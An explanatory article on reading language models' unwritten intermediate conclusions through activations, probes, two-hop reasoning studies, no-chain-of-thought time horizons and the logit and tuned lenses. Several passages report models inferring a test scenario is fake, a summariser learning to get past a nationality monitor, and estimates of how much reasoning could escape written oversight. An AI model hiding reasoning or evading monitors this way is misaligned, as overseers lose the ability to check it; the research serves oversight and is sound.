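# Reading a language model's unspoken intermediate conclusions before they affect its output

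## What an unspoken intermediate conclusion is and where it can be read

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given some words, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, the software picks one, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Many answers depend on an intermediate conclusion that appears in neither the question nor the answer. For example, a model asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has answers "8" without writing the word "spider".

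An unspoken intermediate conclusion is something the model has inferred and may use to produce its output, but has not written. If "spider" is such a conclusion, it exists as a pattern in the numbers the network computes between question and answer. Anyone who can run the model on their own machines can record those numbers. Working out what they mean is much harder, and is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Much of the interest comes from AI safety, since a model could infer that it is being tested, or decide on an action its developers would object to, without writing it down.

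### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. Such a model might be given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" to continue.

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually take one token and rarer words take several. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum". Suppose each of the eleven words here is one token. For each token, the model looks up a vector (a list of several thousand numbers), so it starts with eleven vectors. At this stage, the vector at "webs" encodes little beyond the word itself.

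The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to them. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write a layer as two additions:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h (next layer) = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h stands for the vectors at all positions as they enter the layer. Layers only add to these vectors, so the vector at any position equals its starting value plus everything the layers so far have added there. This running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one position is called an activation, or hidden state. A model with 80 layers that reads eleven tokens produces 880 activations, one after each layer at each position, and a researcher can look for "spider" in any of them.

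Attention carries information between positions. At each position, it assigns weights to the available positions and adds in a mixture of what they hold. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time, and researchers have linked it to the recall of stored facts. Causal masking restricts attention at each position to that position and earlier ones. The vector at "legs" therefore cannot hold a conclusion drawn from "spins webs", which comes later in the sentence. The full description of the animal is first available at "webs", so a conclusion drawn from it can only be at "webs" or "is".

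After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at each position by the unembedding, a matrix that produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Only the prediction at "is" matters for continuing the sentence, and its top token is "8". One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. To write more, the software appends "8" to the text and runs the model again.

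### Where "spider" has to be, and the shortcut that would do without it

Suppose the model has stored two separate facts, that spiders spin webs and that spiders have eight legs, and answers by chaining them. The part of the network that recalls the leg count must then receive the animal's identity as input, and that information can arrive only through the residual stream. So some activation at "webs" or "is", in a layer before the recall of the leg count, must differ according to whether the animal is a spider or an ant. Researchers call this kind of prompt a two-hop question and its unnamed middle item the bridge entity. This argument doesn't establish the form of the representation, which may be spread over thousands of numbers and need not align with the vocabulary entry for "spider".

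A model could instead have learned to go straight from the wording of the question to "8". Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) describe two such shortcuts in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* The subject of the question may often appear with the answer in training text, as pages about webs often mention eight legs. Or the phrasing alone may favour certain answers, since "the number of legs on" tends to precede a small even number, whatever the animal. Either association can produce a correct answer without any bridge entity, and 85% of the questions in one earlier test set were open to such shortcuts. A correct "8" is therefore weak evidence that the model ever represented a spider.

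A model can use both routes at once. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and traced both a chain through Texas and a shortcut operating alongside it. For *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Anthropic researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the spider prompt and could read "spider" in the middle layers. When they replaced that representation with the one for "ant", the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6", which a shortcut from "webs" to "8" would not explain on its own.

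### Facts, settings and plans

"Spider" is a factual middle step, the easiest kind of intermediate conclusion to study because everybody agrees on what it should be.

Models also infer things about the user or the setting. In one of the Anthropic experiments, the prompt casts Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an office assistant with access to company email. The emails show that an executive is having an affair and plans to decommission the assistant that day. The readout (whatever a tool reports about an activation) included "fake" and "fictional" early in this prompt, before the model had produced a word, though nobody had asked whether the scenario was real.

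A plan is different again because it concerns what the model will write later. Given the opening line "The soldier marched into the night," the same model completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The word "fight" was readable at the start of the second line, several words before the model wrote it.

These examples work on different time scales. "Spider" can form and take effect inside a single forward pass, where steps are ordered only by layer. For example, while Claude Opus 4.5 worked on (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 first ranked first in the readout about 70% of the way through the layers, 42 did so somewhat later, and 49 only near the end. All three numbers appeared at one token position, before the model produced any output.

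An intermediate conclusion does not always become readable before the final answer. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two older, small models on questions that chain up to four facts. In Llama 3-8B, on four-fact questions, the final answer became readable at the end of the question at layer 4 on average, slightly before the first bridge entity became readable at the subject's position, between layers 5 and 6. They interpret this as a sign that earlier layers recall information broadly and in parallel, and later layers select from it. They saw no such reversal on two-fact questions like the spider prompt, but the four-fact result is a reason not to assume that the order of layers matches the order of reasoning steps.

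"Fight" and "fake" have to last longer, across many tokens and therefore many forward passes. Each pass has only the model's weights and the text so far, with no separate memory. The conclusions can persist because causal masking prevents a position from drawing on later ones, so adding words leaves the activations at earlier positions unchanged. A conclusion that formed at the line break before the second line is still available to attention when the model reaches the fourth word of that line. A researcher looking for a plan or a belief about the setting therefore has to search along the text as well as through the layers, and may find the conclusion far from the words it affects.

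"Early" here means before the written output. Sion (2026) warns in *Before the Choice* that an activation recorded before the response may still come after the model has in effect committed to one. A readout at "is" comes before the model writes "8", but by the last few layers the answer may already be fixed.

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They produce it token by token through the same layers as any other text, and this procedure doesn't force them to write down every conclusion they form. A conclusion that takes effect within one forward pass can shape the answer, or the chain of thought itself, without becoming a token.

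### Decodable, used, intended

Suppose a tool reports "spider" for the activation at "webs". At a minimum, this suggests that the information is decodable, meaning that a tool can recover it from the activation. Even this is uncertain, because the tool, rather than the model, may have inferred "spider". The activation surely carries traces of the words "animal", "spins" and "webs", and a classifier trained on enough examples could learn that these words go with spiders. Careful studies therefore report a text baseline, the accuracy that a simple classifier reaches from the input words alone.

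A probe, a classifier that takes a model's activations as input, can score lower than a baseline that doesn't use them. Sion had a language model choose between paths in small symbolic worlds and trained a probe to recover where a path the model had not chosen would have led. On 293 matched pairs of worlds, the probe scored 0.020, while a baseline with access only to the text and the model's choice scored 0.195. Sion concludes only that this probe failed to find a representation of the other path, not that the model had none.

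An activation can contain information that the model doesn't use. Information counts as used if changing it changes what the model does, and much decodable information doesn't meet that standard. Barez and colleagues mention leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives a clearer example, in which Claude read short passages in languages such as Spanish. The word "Spanish" was readable whether the task was to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage or spot a sentence in another language. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model named French as the language and Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as the author. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed an inserted French sentence. The model needs to know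 the language to continue the text, so it was getting that knowledge from somewhere other than the representation the tool had found.

Probes show the same gap. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a 2024 Google model. They broke the probe's direction down into smaller components called features. Only about 12% of the features that weighed most in the probe were also among those to which the model's own true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Removing features from this overlap flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for an equal number of features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. A probe can therefore be accurate while relying mostly on features that have little effect on the answer.

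*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) reports a starker split between reading and control in Pythia, a family of older open models with saved copies from throughout their training. At every model size, a probe could recover the target property almost perfectly from the earliest copy examined. But pushing activations along the probe's direction had no more effect than a random push in 43 of 48 combinations of size and training stage. This is evidence against assuming that a direction good for reading is also good for control, although Xun used only the simplest possible push, at a single layer, and a more elaborate intervention might still work.

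A model can also use information that probes largely fail to recover. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, replacing some middle-layer activations changed the predicted count, although probes recovered little about the count from them. So a failed readout does not show that the model lacks the information or does not use it. Barez and colleagues point out that removing information and seeing no change is also inconclusive, because the network may hold a second copy.

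The standard of proof is higher for plans. A later word may be readable early only because the information that predicts it also helps with the current word. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) raises this possibility for stories. Showing that "fight" is a plan requires evidence that it influences both the end of the line and the words leading up to it.

We often can't infer anything about a model's intentions from its use of a piece of information. It can use "spider" without intending anything. Intention is harder to judge when the readout is a word like "fake" or "trick". Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome, and they argue that much apparently deceptive behaviour has simpler explanations. If researchers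 train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice, it probably has a conditioned response to the name and need not be trying to make Alice believe anything. An internal signal that drives the wrong answers would be decodable and used, but it wouldn't show whether the model intended to deceive her. The same is true of a model that plays a deceptive character on request, or one whose prompt has changed what it represents as true, so that its false statement is sincere in context.

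How a behaviour changes with circumstances would show whether it is a strategy or a reflex. A poker player who bluffs would act differently with different beliefs about the opponent, and Smith and colleagues propose testing models in a similar way, by varying the prompt and checking whether the behaviour changes accordingly. They discuss a model that summarises loan applications, trained on data that rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any open mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. That could be concealment, or only a habit of harsher wording that training happened to reward. Smith and colleagues expect it is a habit because the training was so narrow, but they say further investigation is needed to tell.

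## How models chain facts without writing the steps

To continue "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model that chains facts has to recall that John Lennon performed the song and that Yoko Ono was his spouse. The first recall has to happen in an earlier layer than the second.

Studies of models from 2023 and 2024 point to a common route. At "Imagine", the token that completes the description, the early layers retrieve the performer, so the activation there encodes Lennon. In the middle layers, attention carries this to the last token, "is". The later layers at "is" then retrieve Lennon's spouse, and the final ones make "Yoko" the top-scoring token. How much reasoning a model can do without writing it down depends on how reliably it follows this route and how many steps it can fit into it.

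### A score for a name the model never writes

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, needed a number for how strongly a model recalls a bridge entity it doesn't name. They defined an entity recall score for each layer l:

EntRec(l) = log softmax(LayerNorm(x_l) · W_U), read at the first token of the bridge entity

Here x_l is the activation after layer l at the last token of the description, W_U is the unembedding, and LayerNorm is the rescaling the model normally applies just before the unembedding. The formula treats a middle layer as if it were the last one. It computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary and takes the logarithm of the relevant token's probability. If the prompt mentions the singer of "Superstition", that token is "Stevie".

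A single score means little, so researchers compared scores between prompts. They replaced "Superstition" with "Thriller" in "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" and checked whether the score for "Stevie" was higher with the original prompt. They did this for 45,595 prompts on LLaMA-2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023. At the best layer, the original prompt gave the higher score in 71% of cases for the smallest model and 78% for the largest, compared with 50% by chance.

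For the second hop, they asked whether stronger recall of Stevie Wonder makes the model answer more as it would if the prompt had named him. They compared the output probabilities for the two-hop prompt (p₂) with those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" (p₁), using a consistency score:

Consistency = −½ H(p₂, p₁) − ½ H(p₁, p₂)

H is the cross-entropy, which is larger when one distribution predicts the other badly. The researchers then nudged x_l in the direction that raises the entity recall score fastest. Consistency also rose in 64% of cases for the smallest model and 61% for the largest, again compared with 50% by chance. Larger models were better than smaller ones at the first hop but not at the second.

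These tests are weak support for such a strong claim, because a probability that rises from one in a million to two in a million counts as a success. The 78% therefore doesn't mean that the model clearly represented the singer in 78% of prompts. Results also varied widely around the averages, depending on the type of question. For prompts about the president of the country with a given national anthem, the largest model passed the first-hop test almost every time and the second-hop test in 82% of cases.

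### When the bridge forms too late

A few months later, in *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) traced how six open models get from a two-hop question to its answer. They read activations mainly with Patchscopes, a method that uses the model itself to interpret them. They copied an activation from the two-hop question into a second prompt, which listed a few names with short descriptions and ended in a placeholder, and let the model continue. If it went on to describe John Lennon, the unstated intermediate answer, they counted that answer as decodable.

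Patchscopes found the bridge in much earlier layers than the entity recall score did. In the smallest LLaMA-2 model, which has 32 layers, the recall score gave its clearest signal at the very end, while Patchscopes first found the bridge around layer 9 on average. Biran and colleagues conclude that early layers encode the entity in a form that multiplying by the unembedding does not reveal. But some of the difference may come from Patchscopes itself, because a copied activation passes through more layers in the second prompt, and those layers could complete a recall that was only half finished in the first.

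Across six models, researchers could decode the bridge, the intermediate answer that links the two facts, at the end of the phrase describing it in 41% to 78% of questions. The timing is clearest in Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. On questions it answered correctly, the bridge first became decodable at layer 8.9 on average, important information reached the last token around layer 10, and the final answer became decodable there at layer 13.5. The researchers located this transfer of information by blocking attention from the last token to the description, seven layers at a time, and checking whether the answer changed. They also checked when the bridge became decodable at the last token.

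When Llama 3 8B got a question wrong although it could recall both facts separately, the bridge appeared at layer 11.9, about three layers later than on questions it answered correctly, while the transfer came earlier, around layer 7. On average, attention was therefore moving information to the last token before the bridge was ready. In two of the six models, however, the bridge appeared slightly earlier on the failed questions than on the correct ones.

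Lateness matters because a transformer stores each fact in only some of its layers and runs through them once. Suppose layers 8 to 12 can recall Lennon's spouse, but "Lennon" only emerges at layer 14. By then, the computation has already passed the layers that could recall his spouse. To test this explanation, Biran and colleagues used a method they call back-patching, in which they copied an activation from a later layer into the same position in an earlier layer and resumed the forward pass from there. This produced the correct answer for 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the position.

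That range is an upper limit on what back-patching could do in practice, because a question counted as fixed if patching between any pair of layers gave the right answer, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. Still, the patch fixed many questions just by giving the existing layers a second pass at the problem, without adding any knowledge to the model.

### Taking the shortcuts out

All of these results depend on the model not taking a shortcut straight from "Imagine" to "Yoko Ono". Biran and colleagues tried to remove such cases by deleting parts of the question. If a model still answered "Yoko Ono" when given only "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is", they dropped the question for that model.

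Yang and colleagues considered this insufficient, so in their later study of shortcuts they looked for subjects and answers that appear together in training text. They built a dataset, SOCRATES, from about 100,000 candidate questions, such as where the Summer Olympics took place in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Because companies rarely publish their training data, the researchers instead searched 4.8 billion documents from six public collections and removed every question whose subject and answer appeared together in any document. That left 7,232 questions. For each model, they also discarded questions it could answer with the subject blanked out, and answers in which it wrote the intermediate step. Their measure, latent composability, is the share of two-hop questions a model answers correctly, out of those for which it knows both single facts.

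With these controls, composability was about a third of what it was on a comparable dataset without them. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, scored 7.6% when it had to answer at once and 92.8% when it could write out its reasoning. The low score mostly reflects questions whose bridge entity is a year. These make up about 96% of SOCRATES, because the search for shared documents eliminated most questions that go through a country. When answering at once, GPT-4o scored 5.7% on year questions and 84.5% on country questions. Neither score describes two-hop reasoning in general, and the country score is based on fewer than 170 questions.

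The internal readings agree with the scores. Using Patchscopes on Mistral 7B, a small open model, Yang and colleagues decoded the bridge more often when it was a country than when it was a year. They also tested OLMo 7B, whose entire training data is public, at 557 saved stages of its training. They found 110 questions for which it learned both facts and showed no sign of guessing. It answered 13 of them correctly at some stage, and for 12 of those it learned the single facts before the combination. The subject and answer never appeared together in its training data, so a shortcut through shared documents can't explain these 12 cases, though 12 is very few.

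### Facts that exist nowhere else

Another way to exclude memorisation is to invent the facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained four models on facts about made-up people and places, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in the city of Showing. They then asked questions such as where Russ's spouse was born. The training data also included the two-hop question for 450 such chains, so the models could learn what kind of answer to give. The test used 243 other chains, for which the models had seen only the separate facts.

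The models answered the single questions almost perfectly and did well on the two-hop questions when they could reason in writing. When they couldn't, all four scored at chance. The researchers could measure answer probabilities for two of the models, and neither gave the correct city a higher probability than a city from another question chosen at random.

If the only problem were that some facts sit in the wrong layers, models should succeed some of the time, because facts stored at random depths would be in the right order about half the time. Balesni and colleagues still tested this explanation in Llama 3 8B by training the first fact of each chain into lower layers and the second into higher ones, but this didn't help. An extra training objective that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity at layer 10 didn't help either. The model learned to represent the entity for the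 chains it trained on, but not for new ones.

The models could combine invented facts if both had appeared in the same training document, or if both were in the prompt among facts about other people. The first result is ambiguous, since a document that mentions Russ and Showing together could teach a direct link between them. Joining an invented fact to a real one gave clearer evidence. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 datasets of this kind, the model answered about 20% of the questions correctly without written reasoning. The fictional person had never appeared near the answer, so the model must have used Scala as an intermediate step.

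In the paper's 2025 revision, Balesni and colleagues therefore warn that a model can succeed on real facts from memory and can fail on invented ones because it was taught them in an artificial way. They also doubt that trivia is a good stand-in for the reasoning that matters to safety. A model working out how its developers will evaluate it may have most of the relevant facts in its prompt, and they found that models chain facts more easily there. So the failures on Russ and Hay are weak evidence that a model would have to write such reasoning down.

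### Longer chains, and what the upper layers learn

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to answer questions that chain two, three or four invented facts. The training text contained profiles of 500 people, each with 20 relations to others, and questions such as "Who is the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer?" With enough example questions, the models answered 100% of questions about new combinations correctly, even those that chained four facts.

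To see how the model chained the facts, the researchers trained probes to identify each person along the chain. The probes could decode all the intermediate people at the last token before the answer. The researchers also replaced the activations at that token with ones from a question that differed in one intermediate person. The latent reasoning proceeded step by step, with the first person in the chain mattering most at layer 1, the second at layers 2 and 3, and later people in later layers.

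To learn to chain three facts without writing the steps, models needed 10 times as many example questions as they did for two facts. For four facts, they needed 100 times as many. They needed more data because the number of possible combinations of relations multiplies by 20 with every step. When the researchers allowed only one relation in each of the first two steps, the models no longer needed the extra data. Teaching short chains before long ones also reduced the number of questions needed for four facts from 100 times the two-fact amount to 5 times.

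Yao and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the number of layers L that a chain of k facts requires in the worst case, provided that the attention pattern doesn't depend on which person the question is about:

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Here p is the number of bits of precision, d is the length of each activation vector and H is the number of attention heads per layer. The limit grows in proportion to k, as the experiments would suggest, but it is extremely loose. For a model the size of the paper's at 16-bit precision, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the theorem does not rule out one layer handling any chain that could have been tested. The evidence that real models need more layers for longer chains comes from the experiments.

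*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) offers the best explanation so far of why these models succeeded where those of Balesni and colleagues failed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer model on a large set of single facts but used only some of them in two-hop training questions. The model could later combine a first fact that had never appeared in a two-hop question with a second fact that had. If the second fact had appeared only by itself, the model's accuracy stayed near chance however long they trained it.

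The difficulty was in what the upper layers had learned. The lower layers had already formed a bridge representation by layer 5, and once the model had learned to generalise, this representation was much the same whichever fact had led to it. When a model learns a single fact, such as that Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono, it can look up the answer in the lower layers because the name "Lennon" is in the text. The upper layers only have to convert the result into an output token. In a two-hop question, the upper layers receive "Lennon" as an internal representation and must look up the spouse themselves, which they have never had to do for that fact. Zhang and colleagues found that, for single facts, a plain matrix multiplication predicted the final activation from the one at layer 5 almost perfectly. The fit was clearly worse for two-hop questions, as one would expect if the upper layers still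 had a lookup to perform.

This fits the earlier results well. Yao and colleagues held out combinations at random, so nearly every fact in their tests had already been part of another chain, whereas Hay's birthplace never had. A real fact, such as who created Scala, may well have been part of a chain somewhere in Llama 3's vast training data, but nobody has checked.

Zhang and colleagues repaired the failure in two ways. They trained the upper layers on internal representations of the missing facts, and, in a separate model, they made the top four layers share weights with the bottom four. The second design in effect runs the same four layers twice, so the model can look up the same facts on both passes. That design generalised to every type of test question. Back-patching similarly sends a late activation through early layers again.

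The steps are less orderly in larger models trained on ordinary text. Liu and colleagues found that answers to four-fact questions appeared early in Llama 3 8B. But in their other model, GPT-J, the answer to such questions appeared at layer 9.5 on average, well after the first bridge at layer 5.4, although this result is based on only 42 questions.

Liu and colleagues liken an early answer at the last token to intuition. In GPT-J, disturbing the early layers' activations at the end of the question reduced the probability of the correct answer more than disturbing the subject did, especially for longer chains. The effect was much weaker in Llama 3 8B. The researchers think shortcuts may occur when this early signal determines the answer directly. Some of the early answers may be such shortcuts, because they didn't remove questions whose subject and answer occur together in training text. When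 an answer appears before its supposed premises, someone reading the activations can't tell from the order alone whether it is a shortcut or a guess that slower reasoning later confirms.

### How far current models get

The best models now score much higher than those tested in 2024. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, was tested on a new set of chained questions without written reasoning. It scored 60% on two-fact questions and 34% on three-fact questions. A typical question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which a famous person died. Guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 9.7% and 3.9%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored higher than its successor, Opus 4.5, so progress wasn't steady even within one company. All the models scored at or near chance on four-fact questions.

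Google offers no way to turn off Gemini's reasoning, so the test used a workaround to suppress it, and there is a small chance that hidden reasoning still affected the scores. The scores also depend on filler at the end of the prompt, the numbers from 1 to 300, which have nothing to do with the question. Without them, Gemini's scores fell to 46% and 18%. Filler gives the model more token positions to compute at but doesn't add layers, so the extra computation runs mostly in parallel and can't by itself lengthen the longest possible chain of steps.

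In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went well beyond this. To answer one group of test questions, a model had to start from a city, identify the inventor its airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Harder versions described the city indirectly. The models had to give the final answer immediately, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens.

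| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Each description adds a step, and Astra's accuracy falls as the chain grows. These are only a few hand-written questions, each asked 20 or 50 times, and they are among the most striking of the 24 in the test. But Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24. Roughly, Sol could manage two or three steps and Astra four or five, even with some fairly obscure facts. The questions were new, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers.

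Astra's design may be part of the reason. Fortune (2026) reported that the model uses recurrent depth, which means it passes its activations through some of its layers repeatedly before it produces a token. Researchers worried that more of its reasoning would happen where nobody can read it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues replied that the company had limited how far it uses the technique. The work on small models suggests that looping would help with chained facts in particular, because a bridge entity that forms late could still reach the layers that store the next fact on a later pass. But Astra and Sol differ in many other ways, and OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model. A larger model without loops could also do more before each token.

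Few decisions resemble fact-chaining riddles, so counting the facts a model can chain is a limited way to measure its reasoning. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tried to measure unwritten reasoning on a more general scale. With colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and elsewhere, they tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on questions from 43 benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, coding and the detection of sabotage. The models had to answer without writing any reasoning first. The researchers estimated how long a person would need for each question, then fitted a curve of each model's success rate against that time. A model's time horizon is the time at which its curve crosses 50%.

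For GPT-5.5 the horizon was about three minutes, and across the series it had doubled roughly every 373 days. Both numbers are uncertain, since the 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 167 to 691 days and another language model estimated human times where none had been recorded. Some of the benchmarks also test plain recall, which involves little reasoning however long it takes. As a check, Ward and colleagues measured each question's difficulty by how many tokens of written reasoning o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, needed to solve it. Without writing out any reasoning, GPT-5.5 could solve questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens.

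They judge that three minutes might be enough for a single decision, such as whether to follow an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test, but probably too little for complicated long-term scheming, such as coordinating with other copies of the model. The figure measures how much reasoning a model could leave unwritten, and they don't claim that current models are hiding anything. It is a lower bound, since a model might learn to encode reasoning in text that looks innocent.

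On the same questions, Astra scored at least 98% in ten benchmarks and correctly answered every item in a lookup task with chains of up to ten steps. GPT-5.5 had scored 63% on that task. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's time horizon without chain of thought is between eight minutes and one hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes using mathematics alone.

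The estimate depends heavily on an assumption about tasks that nobody ran. A curve fitted to the real questions alone gives 2.5 hours, with almost no upper limit, because too few questions were hard enough for the model to fail. To constrain the curve, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. That assumption is hard to defend for the shortest tasks, since Astra might well solve some that take two hours. Astra's abilities are also very uneven. It scored 78% on chess puzzles but only 15% on KenKen, a number puzzle that takes people far less than an hour.

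Even the low end of the range is more than double GPT-5.5's three minutes. Before Astra, Ward and colleagues projected about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 by 2030, and wrote that 25 minutes would allow much more subversion than models at the time were capable of.

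## The logit lens and the tuned lens

A lens uses a fixed map for each layer to turn an activation into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. It is the easiest way to look for an intermediate conclusion such as "spider", because it works on any activation and doesn't require deciding in advance what to look for. The logit lens, the oldest, needs no training, and the tuned lens adds a learned correction. Researchers designed both to follow how a model's prediction of the next token develops from layer to layer. Finding the steps that lead to that prediction is a somewhat different task, and the difference matters a lot when looking for intermediate conclusions.

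### Setting the remaining layers to zero

Every layer adds an update to the residual stream. Suppose the activation at some layer is h_l, and the layers still to come will add the updates F_l, F_{l+1} and so on up to F_L. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the model's final scores as

scores = W_U · norm(h_l + F_l + F_{l+1} + … + F_L)

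Here W_U is again the unembedding and norm the rescaling just before it. The logit lens sets all the remaining updates to zero and converts the resulting scores, also called logits, into probabilities:

readout at layer l = softmax(W_U · norm(h_l))

The readout is therefore what the model would output if the remaining layers added nothing. The entity recall score Yang and colleagues used for "Stevie" is the logarithm of one entry in this readout.

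A researcher who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 and tried it on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The readouts moved fairly steadily towards the final output from one layer to the next.

This is easy to explain in late layers, where few updates remain, so replacing them with zero changes little. After the last layer, it changes nothing. Residual connections also help because layers only add to the stream, so a push towards the output direction for "spider" stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Training also usually penalises large weights, which probably favours many small changes over a few drastic ones and keeps neighbouring layers in similar coordinates.

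This guarantees nothing about the middle of the network, because only the last activation has to suit the unembedding. Earlier activations have to suit the layers that follow them, and those layers can learn to use whatever format they receive. Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from the logit lens before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model from 2021. In two other open models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half of the layers was often the input word at that position.

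### A model with two numbers and three words

A very small example shows how a lens can fail on an activation that has lost nothing. Suppose activations have only two numbers and the vocabulary has three words, with these rows in the unembedding:

- "spider": (1, 0)
- "ant": (0, 1)
- "8": (−1, −1)

If we ignore the rescaling, a word's score is the dot product of its row with the activation. If the model represents a spider as (3, 1), "spider" scores 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3, "ant" scores 1 and "8" scores −4. The softmax turns these into 88%, 12% and less than 0.1%, so the lens gives the right word.

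Now suppose an earlier layer holds the same information rotated a quarter turn anticlockwise, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). The spider is then at (−1, 3).

| Animal and format | Activation | Score for "spider" | Score for "ant" | Score for "8" | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider, output format | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | −4 | "spider", 88% |
| Spider, rotated | (−1, 3) | −1 | 3 | −2 | "ant", 98% |
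| Ant, output format | (1, 3) | 1 | 3 | −4 | "ant", 88% |
| Ant, rotated | (−3, 1) | −3 | 1 | 2 | "8", 73% |

The lens now gives "ant" for the spider and "8" for the ant. It assigns the wrong animal an even higher probability than it previously gave the right one, so a confident readout can still be wrong. But the rotated activations are just as informative as the originals. Rotating (−1, 3) back a quarter turn gives exactly (3, 1), and a later layer that works with the rotated format could use the activations as they are. A linear probe could tell the two animals apart perfectly, for example by checking whether the second number is above 2.

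Something like this happens in real networks. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) built a language model whose units are easier to interpret than usual. The paper found that the residual stream in the middle layers was in a rotated frame, which the logit lens decoded incorrectly. A correction for each layer made the computation behind a completion visible several layers earlier.

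### Learning the correction

Belrose and colleagues trace the logit lens's errors to two causes. The first is that the updates from later layers usually don't average to zero. If the last ten layers add roughly the same vector for every text, the model can come to rely on it, and the logit lens, which leaves that vector out, will be off by a constant. The second is that the way layers represent information drifts with depth. In Pythia 12B, for example, two dimensions with unusually large variance appear at layer 4 and dominate the statistics of the layers after it. Even when those dimensions are excluded, the representation changes gradually from layer to layer.

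The tuned lens corrects both with a matrix A_l and a vector b_l for each layer:

readout at layer l = softmax(W_U · norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

The vector b_l adds the missing constant, and the matrix A_l converts the layer's format into the one the unembedding uses. According to the documentation of the *Tuned Lens* software, activations may be rotated, shifted or stretched between layers, and this kind of map, called affine, can undo all three. In the toy model, A_l would reverse the quarter turn and b_l would be zero.

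Nobody tells the lens which rotation to undo. It learns A_l and b_l by matching the model's own final output, and the measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v)), summed over all tokens v

This is zero when the model's final output distribution p and the readout distribution q agree, and large when q gives little probability to tokens that are likely under p. The model stays frozen during training. Each matrix starts as the identity, so the tuned lens begins as a logit lens and changes only through training. Belrose and colleagues trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and training a full set of corrections took less than an hour on one machine with eight GPUs.

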